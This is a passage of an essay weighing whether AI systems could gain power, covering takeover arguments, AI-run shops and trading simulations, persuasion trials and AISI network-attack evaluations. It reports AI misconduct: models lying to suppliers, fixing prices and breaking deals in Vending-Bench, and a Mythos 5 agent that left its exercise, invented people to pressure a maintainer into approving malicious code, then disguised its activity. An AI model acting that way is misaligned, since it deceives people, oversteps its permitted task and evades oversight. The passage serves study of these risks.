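He concludes that an AI wouldn't need godlike technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. It would only need an advantage over its opponents like the one Cortés had. In one scenario, a group of people with AI advisers defeats its rivals, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers. But the Spaniards were presumably no more intelligent than the Aztecs. Their advantage was experience, and no AI has experience of conquering anything. The comparison applies only if intelligence can take the place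 of that experience, perhaps with the help of everything people have written about past conquests.

### Problems too easy or too hard

The political commentator Richard Hanania argues that extra intelligence is of little use in politics, though he warns that he is a complete novice on AI and has little confidence in his argument. If he is right, intelligence can't take the place of political experience. His *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* discusses Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. To do that, the machine would have to defeat every government, including the Chinese Communist Party.

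Hanania says that extra intelligence can stop helping because a problem is either too easy or too hard. Once someone understands that 5 × 5 = 25, being cleverer adds nothing. He would expect someone with an IQ of 120 to give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80 about how America could bring democracy to China, but he isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would be better than 120. And no amount of intelligence, at least on any scale we are used to, would be enough to persuade Xi Jinping to resign and try to play football for the Kansas City Chiefs. Hanania suspects that most problems are too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help, and that people overrate intelligence because they pay attention to the few in between.

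He doubts that a machine could learn to take over the world by practising in simulations, as chess programs learned chess. Chess programs could learn that way because a simulated game is the same as a real one, whereas a simulated country is only somebody's guess about how a country works. Societies are also hard to simulate because the number of relationships grows much faster than the number of people. Three people form 3 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The machine could only find out whether its model of society was accurate by testing it on the real one, which it doesn't yet control.

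The machine could instead proceed one step at a time, first avoiding being switched off, then gaining control of its company, and so on. Hanania replies that each step would be harder than the last, and that people and other AI systems would have time to respond. A very intelligent machine might foresee these difficulties and continue making paperclips rather than seek power.

His argument works if taking power is too hard for any mind, however capable. Stalin, Cortés and Pizarro are evidence against that, because they took control of very large societies without having an accurate model of a whole society. Many others tried and failed, so these cases don't show that a planner could count on succeeding, only that taking power isn't in the same class of problem as getting Xi Jinping to play for the Chiefs.

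In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern criticises the related argument that AI will be weak because many problems need steeply more computing power as they grow. One of his objections is that a slight advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate return. For example, a player who wins 55% of individual games will win a 101-game match about 84% of the time.

A single failed step may be enough to end a takeover attempt. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan has only about an 11% chance. This favours Hanania, but a better planner with a 95% chance at each step would succeed about 60% of the time. Hanania's argument therefore depends on extra intelligence hardly raising the chance at each step, and on the machine having no way round politics. A reader of his essay suggested that a machine could get round politics by using new science to overpower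 people without having to manipulate them.

### Plans that depend on other people

The obstacle Hanania sees is that society is too complicated to predict. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus emphasises that other people also lie, cheat and refuse to cooperate. He borrows the term "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for everything that goes wrong between a plan and its result. He complains that only the humans suffer from it in stories about AI takeover.

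Elkus's main example is Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which Putin planned largely in secret with a few close associates. He needed to know who in Ukraine would fight and who would help him, but he relied on informants, spies and officials who all had reasons to tell him what he wanted to hear. Despite his enormous power, he couldn't get accurate information. Elkus also describes Uber and Lyft drivers who together tricked the companies' software into raising fares. An AI that tried to manage people would have to deal with millions who would mislead it in the same ways.

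Elkus acknowledges that this doesn't decisively refute the takeover stories. It would only if an AI had to rely on people who could mislead it and had no good way to check what they said. Some systems would be in that position, but others might read the original messages instead of a frightened official's summary, or ask a thousand people separately and compare the answers.

Rulers don't always lose power when their plans fail, either. Stalin ignored repeated warnings that Germany was about to attack in 1941, yet he stayed in power after the disaster that followed. Four years after Russia invaded Ukraine, the person arguing with Patel ranked Putin the third most powerful person in the world. People who already have authority can survive mistakes that would ruin an outsider, so friction is a bigger obstacle to an AI trying to gain power than to one that people have already put in charge of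 something.

### Limits on the authority people give to machines

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that because ability and power are different, policy should concentrate on limiting the power that AI systems have, regardless of their capabilities. For instance, a company could let a model prepare payments but require an employee to approve them. The model might have more information about the company's accounts than anyone who works there and still be unable to spend any money on its own.

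This could work even if nobody agrees on what intelligence is or how to measure it. But it requires people to be the only source of a system's power, which is false if the system can steal passwords or money. It also requires people to keep refusing to hand over authority when they could profit from handing it over.

Patel's automated firms make the second condition doubtful. If a company that lets AI approve payments can serve customers faster and more cheaply than one that waits for a human signature, the cautious company will lose business. It may drop the signature too, without anyone deciding that machines should control more of the economy. Rules that applied to every company would remove this pressure, at least within one country. A firm run by AI would also start with much of what Patel says a lone genius lacks: a bank account, enforceable contracts, and customers used to trusting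 companies whose managers they have never met. How soon this matters depends on whether AI models are good enough at business to beat firms run by people.

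## AI shopkeepers: how models do at running a business

In early 2025 Anthropic let one of its models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a shop for staff in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, stocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesalers.

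Claudius was good at the parts of the job that resemble research. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. But it lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where staff could get it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

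The steepest loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, and others then wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking their cost, so it sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Staff also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. One employee questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic employees when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

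Andon Labs saw the same thing in other offices. By August 2025 it had seven machines with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). One agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, offered $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent worked out that it would be giving him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, called this an incredible investment, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

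### A manager and a checklist

Anthropic's follow-up report from December, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had customer records, a list of what each item had cost, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. An AI agent called Seymour Cash was its chief executive, and another, Clothius, designed T-shirts and other branded goods. The business expanded to New York and London, and as the phase went on it mostly stopped having loss-making weeks.

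Cash, the chief executive, probably did little to bring this about. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. When Claudius asked permission to be lenient with a customer, Cash said yes about eight times as often as no. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic gives more credit to a simple procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

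It's hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in the same period. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, but when they tried new tricks, they often succeeded. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, until someone told them about a 1958 law that bans onion futures. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. It also believed an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a human employee called Mihir was now the chief executive.

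Wall Street Journal reporters tried harder to trick the AI shopkeeper when Anthropic put a vending machine in their newsroom. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, reports that it had lost more than $1,000 after three weeks. The reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, and Futurism reports that it also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The improvements that made the office shop profitable were therefore not enough to protect a shop whose customers were trying to make it fail.

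### A year of trading in simulation

Before Andon Labs put vending machines in real offices, it built a simulation that gives every model the same task. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The model had to find wholesalers, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another AI model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula decided how much customers bought. Suppose the machine sells 10 cans of a drink a day at the usual price of $2, and each 1% rise in price cuts sales by 1.5%. At $2.40 it would sell 7 a day. If the drink costs $1 wholesale, the daily profit on it would fall from $10 to $9.80.

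Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who played once, for five hours and with no preparation, finished with $844. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged $335, less than it started with. Sonnet's results were inconsistent. It failed to increase its net worth in two of the five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing and ended with $476. Its lead over the person came mostly from unsold stock, which counted towards net worth, and the two were about level in cash. Even in its best run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it should have used what it had in storage.

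Many of the failures began with a trivial misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the model tried to stock the machine that morning, although the goods could arrive later in the day. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run Sonnet decided instead that the business had failed, declared it closed, and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

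The current version is harder. It lasts a full simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and only the money in the account at the end counts, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held an early record of $5,478. Claude Opus 4.6 raised this to $8,018 in February 2026, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. By July Opus 5 led with an average of $11,182, the Japanese technology site TechFeed reports. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times as much, though this is a calculation rather than a score anyone achieved.

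### Whether cheating pays

The instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, and several models have lied and fixed prices. Some of this happened in the Arena, a version where models run competing machines and can email and trade with one another.

The table shows how much money each model took in and how it behaved. Its main sources are Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers another Anthropic model. Details of Opus 5's behavior come from *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

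| Model | Takings | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 alone, a record at the time | Lied about paying a refund, misled suppliers, tried to fix prices |
| Opus 4.7 | Best solo score as of June 2026; lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena | Never accepted an offer to fix prices |
| Opus 4.8 | Far less than Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, but less often; Andon Labs found no other deception |
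| Fable 5 | Less than Opus 4.7 | Started price-fixing, lied to a supplier about a rival quote |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 alone, a new record; second in the Arena | Broke 11 agreements with rivals, lied to suppliers |

The models that cheated are at both the top and the bottom of the rankings. GPT-5.5 won with tactics that Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) calls clean. That description comes from Sam Altman, whose company makes the model, but Andon Labs also reports that GPT-5.5 turned down price-fixing. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less, mostly because it was a worse trader. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, paid honest ones about twice as much, and often left its vending machine nearly empty.

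Some of the tricks probably made money. One price-fixing agreement let Opus 4.8 raise the price of its main drinks by about 34%. To find out whether dishonesty pays overall, Andon Labs would have to compare how much money the same model takes in with and without it.

News reports overstated the connection. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says that Opus 5 won a competition with $11,182 by lying and breaking deals, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the same figure for the competition. But according to TechFeed, Opus 5 earned that sum when it played alone. In the Arena competition, it earned about $7,000 and came second to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned about $7,400.

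Sol had cheated too. Reece (2026) relays TechCrunch's account that Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks for less than $2.15 and then charged $2.14. Customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest option, so undercutting rivals by one cent could win most of the sales.

It's unclear whether the models would treat real people this way, because they often realise they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but knowing this didn't stop it from considering, later in the same run, whether to propose a price-fixing deal that could pass as "market stabilization".

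### Exam scores and takings

In 2025 models were far better at exams than at business. Backlund and Petersson observed that models had reached PhD level in many academic fields, yet most of the models they tested on running a business ended with less money than one unprepared person did. A year later the two abilities sometimes went together. Opus 4.6, for example, ranked first in both Vending-Bench 2 and the Intelligence Index, which combines many exam-style tests.

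Among the strongest models, though, exam scores are a poor guide to takings. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 35.4% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, compared with 22.9% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also scored higher on a test of command-line work, 82.7% to 69.4%. Yet Opus 4.7 had the highest takings when running a business alone, while GPT-5.5 won when the two competed.

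Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ even more, scoring 30.2% and 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but Sol earned slightly more in the Arena. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Fable 5 a score of 70.5% on a programming test, almost the same as Opus 5's 70%, but Fable 5 earned less as a shopkeeper than even the older Opus 4.7.

A few hundred dollars' difference between Sol and Opus 5 could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the poor results of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because Andon Labs tried both at several settings and they always earned less than Opus 4.7. If one underlying ability determined how well a model does at everything, a newer and generally stronger model shouldn't be worse at running a shop than an older one. These results fit slightly better with the "contingent" world, in which developers have to improve each ability separately.

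AI models still do worse at running a business than on exams, but the gap has narrowed. Earlier models would give up over a late delivery, while newer ones can trade for a simulated year and end it with 22 times the money they started with. But even the best of them, Opus 5, which solves 97.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, earns less than a fifth of what Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could.

### A real shop with a lease and staff

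A return of 22 times the starting money depends on starting with little money. One vending machine couldn't turn $1 million into $22 million, because it has too few customers. A larger business also has costs and problems that the simulation leaves out.

Andon Labs opened a larger business in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease on a shop, Andon Market, at $7,500 a month, and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model. Luna found decorators, interviewed applicants and hired two shop assistants. Luna began with money and staff, unlike Patel's lone genius.

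The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report that draws on Bloomberg. Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. The rent alone is about $250 a day.

Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on the New York Times, reports that Luna kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff and then put them on sale. Mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's finding that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

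A human manager might also have lost money. New shops often do at first, the rent is high, and Andon Labs says it opened the shop to study AI rather than to make a profit. Without a similar human-run shop for comparison, we can't tell how much of the loss Luna caused. But location and rent don't explain why the shop closed for days because of a rota. The shop also shows how much a business run by AI still depends on people. Andon Labs signed the lease and is the staff's legal employer, and its own employees sort out the pay when Luna cancels a shift.

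### Why capable models trade badly

Poor memory explains some of the mistakes. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an assistant who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written. When an agent's record of past events gets too long for the model to read, the software replaces it with a summary, and details disappear. Andon Labs suspects that this hurt Opus 4.8. At its highest reasoning setting, the model wrote about five times as much as at a lower one, had its record summarised more than twice as often, and earned less.

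But memory can't be the only problem. Fable 5 earned about the same at every setting. In the original Vending-Bench, Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it a larger memory.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also blame the way developers train models to be helpful. This would explain the discounts, and the problem may be correctable, since later models bargain hard and sometimes lie to get a better price. But a model might score very well in the simulation and still be unable to say no to a friendly customer. The original version simulated customers with a formula, so nobody could ask for a discount, and even Vending-Bench 2 has nothing like a newsroom full of reporters trying to get free goods.

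Better tools clearly help. Claudius was less likely to sell at a loss once it could see what its stock had cost. But the newsroom machine lost money even though Anthropic had learned from the first phase, and a list of costs would not have kept Claudius from believing that Mihir was the chief executive.

That mistake looks more like a lack of social judgement. A human shopkeeper would wonder why a customer was so keen to change who ran the shop. The models do have some grasp of others' motives, though. Sol's offer to its rivals worked because Sol correctly predicted that they would keep to the agreed price. The shops mainly show weakness at one part of social competence, noticing when people are trying to influence you. Persuasion experiments are a better test of another part, influencing them.

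It isn't yet clear which of these causes matters most. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of AI-run vending businesses, notes that final results show little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It therefore also measures how well agents handle different parts of the business at each site.

An AI system that is bad at running a shop may still be dangerous. Most of Claudius's worst losses came from dealing with people who wanted something from it, and that weakness would matter much less in a task without such people. The weakness could even make a model more dangerous, because a criminal could use the kind of story customers used to get free tungsten cubes to persuade an agent with access to a company's bank account to send him money.

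## Persuasion trials: whether AI models lack social skill

Claudius's customers often talked it into bad deals, but someone who is easily persuaded may still be good at persuading others. If AI models are the socially inept nerds that Alexander says people imagine, they should be bad at persuading too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first circulated in June 2026) compared AI models with very good human persuaders. It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

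In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about something other than politics. For example, if final agreement averaged 41 in the control group and 49 among similar people who had talked to a debater, the debater's effect was 8 points.

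The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose which ten proposals everyone would argue for, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The other human persuaders were ordinary people who do paid tasks online, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. All except the online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers told the AI models to persuade with facts and evidence.

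| Persuaders | Number | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

The six models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. No individual human did better than the AI average, and the highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points.

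Coaching didn't help the debaters much. Forty-three of them returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved so little that the change could have been chance.

The fourth experiment measured how much people gave to charity. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and asked them to raise money for the same charity. After the conversation, each of the 2,888 participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7p a person and Opus 4.6 by about 21p. The canvassers were presumably more used to talking to people than typing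 to them, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than signing up for a monthly donation.

### Why the AI models won

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive. The AI models sent 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version that limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as the debaters', and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

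The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Slowing the AI also changed the length and timing of its messages, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of claims made the difference. But persuasiveness was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words.

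A socially awkward expert might also argue this way, but people at a party would find an excuse to leave if someone answered every remark with 294 words of evidence. The participants in these trials had agreed to a conversation and were being paid for it, so they had a reason to stay and read. Knowledge may therefore matter more in these trials, and charm less, than in ordinary life.

The AI models' expertise and patient audience don't fully explain their success, though. Even without its advantage in speed, the AI did as well as some of the best debaters in the world. Human persuaders did no better when they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening than when they relied on facts. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. Those ratings may partly reflect goodwill towards whoever had just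 convinced them, but they're hard to reconcile with the idea that AI models put people off.

### Whether persuasiveness comes with general ability

If persuasiveness needs special training, a company can leave that training out, but if it comes with general ability, any capable reasoner the company builds will also be persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. The study tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, using much the same before-and-after ratings as the 2026 trials.

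To measure the effect of size, they compared models that differed in how much computing had gone into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. They gave all these models the same basic training in conversation. To measure the effect of persuasion training, they trained a separate model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the separate model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

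| Change | Extra persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing, same conversation training | 1.8 |
| Ten times as much computing, models trained by their own developers | 0.3, possibly zero |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, freely available models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
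| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues measured these gains against baseline effects of roughly 7 to 10 points, so an extra two or three points is a big improvement. Reply-picking raised the effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Getting the same three points from size alone would take about 40 times as much computing, since each tenfold increase adds 1.8 points. Training a model to imitate successful conversations produced no clear gain.

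Some persuasiveness seems to come with general ability. The larger models were more persuasive even though nobody had trained them to persuade, and a sentence telling a model to use evidence increased its persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing did. A model can follow that instruction only if it has already learned many relevant facts. Opus 4.6, the best persuader in the 2026 trials, also topped a general ranking of AI models earlier that year.

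The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the newer one's 3.5-point advantage must come from later training, but outsiders don't know what that training was. OpenAI may have been trying to make the model more helpful or more informative, and made it more persuasive by accident. So a company that never trains for persuasion could still end up with a very persuasive model.

But the Llama result also shows that a developer can make a model much more persuasive without making it any cleverer. In the terms Epoch AI used for benchmark scores, the world is partly "deep", meaning that one ability brings others with it, and partly "contingent", meaning that developers get what they train for. Persuasion by evidence is also the social skill most likely to come with general knowledge, whereas noticing that a friendly customer is lying takes other abilities. In late 2025, reporters persuaded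 one AI model to give away the contents of a vending machine, even though other models were out-arguing debate champions at the time.

Models also seem to have improved quickly. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, and 20 experienced debaters. The model won 51.2% of them and came sixth out of 21. That put it about even with good debaters, whereas models in the later trials were clearly ahead of champions. The results aren't directly comparable, because judges scored the earlier debates and the later trials measured changes in people's opinions.

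### What happened to accuracy

In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that combining the most effective model, instructions and training would produce a persuasive effect of about 16 points, and that about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

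The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since a large Llama model became no more convincing when the researchers told it to make things up. More likely, the false claims appeared because a model pushed to produce a great many facts uses some bad ones. Similarly, a speaker who needs thirty arguments rather than three may have to include doubtful ones.

In the 2026 trials, participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to say that their partner had lied or made things up. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone who gets 37 claims in 14 minutes can inspect very few of them, so the trials probably measured both persuasion and manipulation.

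The methods that did best in a single conversation might do badly in a relationship that lasts for years, because people will eventually notice if a colleague is wrong about three facts in ten, and will stop listening. A persuader who will never meet the listener again doesn't face that risk.

### From one conversation to lasting trust

Most of the effect of a single conversation wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which may not be a real effect. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, their donations showed no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

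Even short-lived changes of opinion could matter just before an election. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on related experiments with voters who knew they were talking to an AI. In Canada and Poland, about one in ten changed which candidate they said they would vote for, and in the United States about one in 25. David Rand, a senior author of the research, pointed out that people may not vote the way they say they will. A campaign would also have to get people to talk politics with a chatbot at length without pay.

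Changing someone's mind is also different from earning their trust. A stranger on a train might convince a man that the railways should be nationalised, but the man still wouldn't give the stranger his house keys. He might give them to a neighbour who argues badly but has fed his cat every summer for ten years. The neighbour has had many chances to steal from him and hasn't, and no argument can replace that record.

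Nobody has tested whether an AI model can build up that kind of trust over years. All the human persuaders in the 2026 trials were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. Companies replace their models every few months, which makes a long record harder to build, but people may come to trust the product instead of the model, as they trust a bank whose staff keep changing. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so some of this trust may already be forming.

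The little evidence about AI models leading an organisation is unfavourable. Seymour Cash approved most of the leniency it was supposed to prevent, and Luna's staff rota closed the shop for days. A company had given each of them the job, so neither had to win over a sceptical workforce first. The trials resemble holding political office even less. An office comes with authority that other people grant, which Patel thinks is the main source of power. When a chatbot wins votes for a candidate, the candidate gets that authority, not the chatbot.

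Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships and shaping what whole societies think. He concludes that AI models probably don't yet beat professionals outside the laboratory. His examples of peak human ability include Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. Debating champions excel at a much narrower skill. Experienced negotiators, salespeople and politicians haven't been tested against the AI, and they might do better.

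### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get a real person to approve malicious code for a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. The agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, was one of several that AISI had given a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to find out what the models could do. The agent went outside the exercise when it targeted the project.

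The agent needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it researched the maintainers, invented several people and posed as them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI found no evidence that it had caused real harm.

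The maintainer was much harder to persuade than the participants in the persuasion trials. Those participants had no particular reason to distrust their partner, and agreeing cost them nothing or, in the donation experiment, at most £1. The maintainer could examine the code, had a project to protect and didn't have to decide within 14 minutes. The invented people also had no history of useful work, and inventing more of them couldn't change that.

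Human attackers have succeeded by being more patient. In a case that came to light in 2024, someone calling himself Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a widely used file-compression program. Other accounts, probably fake, complained to its maintainer that work was going too slowly. Jia Tan became a maintainer himself and then added a hidden way into other people's computers. The false identities helped, but Jia Tan had already earned some trust. An AI agent could in principle also do two years of useful programming, perhaps for many projects at once.

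One refusal is little evidence of how often such an attempt would work. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic reran the episode from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This suggests that the attempt was not a fluke for that model, but it isn't evidence that another maintainer would have given in. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

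An attacker also needs to persuade only one person, whereas a politician needs the support of millions. If one maintainer in a hundred would give in, an agent that approached 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance would be lower, because maintainers talk to each other and websites close suspicious accounts, so each failure makes the next attempt harder.

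## Network attacks: harm that needs nobody's trust

The agent that pressed an open-source maintainer to approve its code failed because one person refused. Many attacks on computer networks don't need anyone's approval, so they can show how much damage a capable reasoner could do without customers, voters or followers.

Ordinary cybercrime does use a good deal of deception. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) showing that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of these are phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone with a fake message, and the misuse of a real account, for which the attacker may have tricked someone out of a password. The other two are attacks on flaws in public-facing software and in remote-access services, which an attacker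 with no social skill could still carry out.

### A 32-step attack on an imaginary company

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test how far an AI model could get in a network attack by itself. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and the attacker starts with access to one part of it. The goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The attacker has to explore the network, get into one computer, and use passwords found there to get into others until it reaches the database. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

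In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to reach the end, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' exercises in computer security. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

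Ten attempts are very few, so some of the rise from three to six may be luck. The improvement may also have been small. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that finishes 30% of the time must then succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, and one that finishes 60% of the time, about 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often try again. But as in the ten-step takeover example, a small gain in reliability at each step can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

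The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. This simulation includes the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers.

In both simulations, no staff were watching for intruders, most of the usual security software was missing, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

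### A network without a planted weakness

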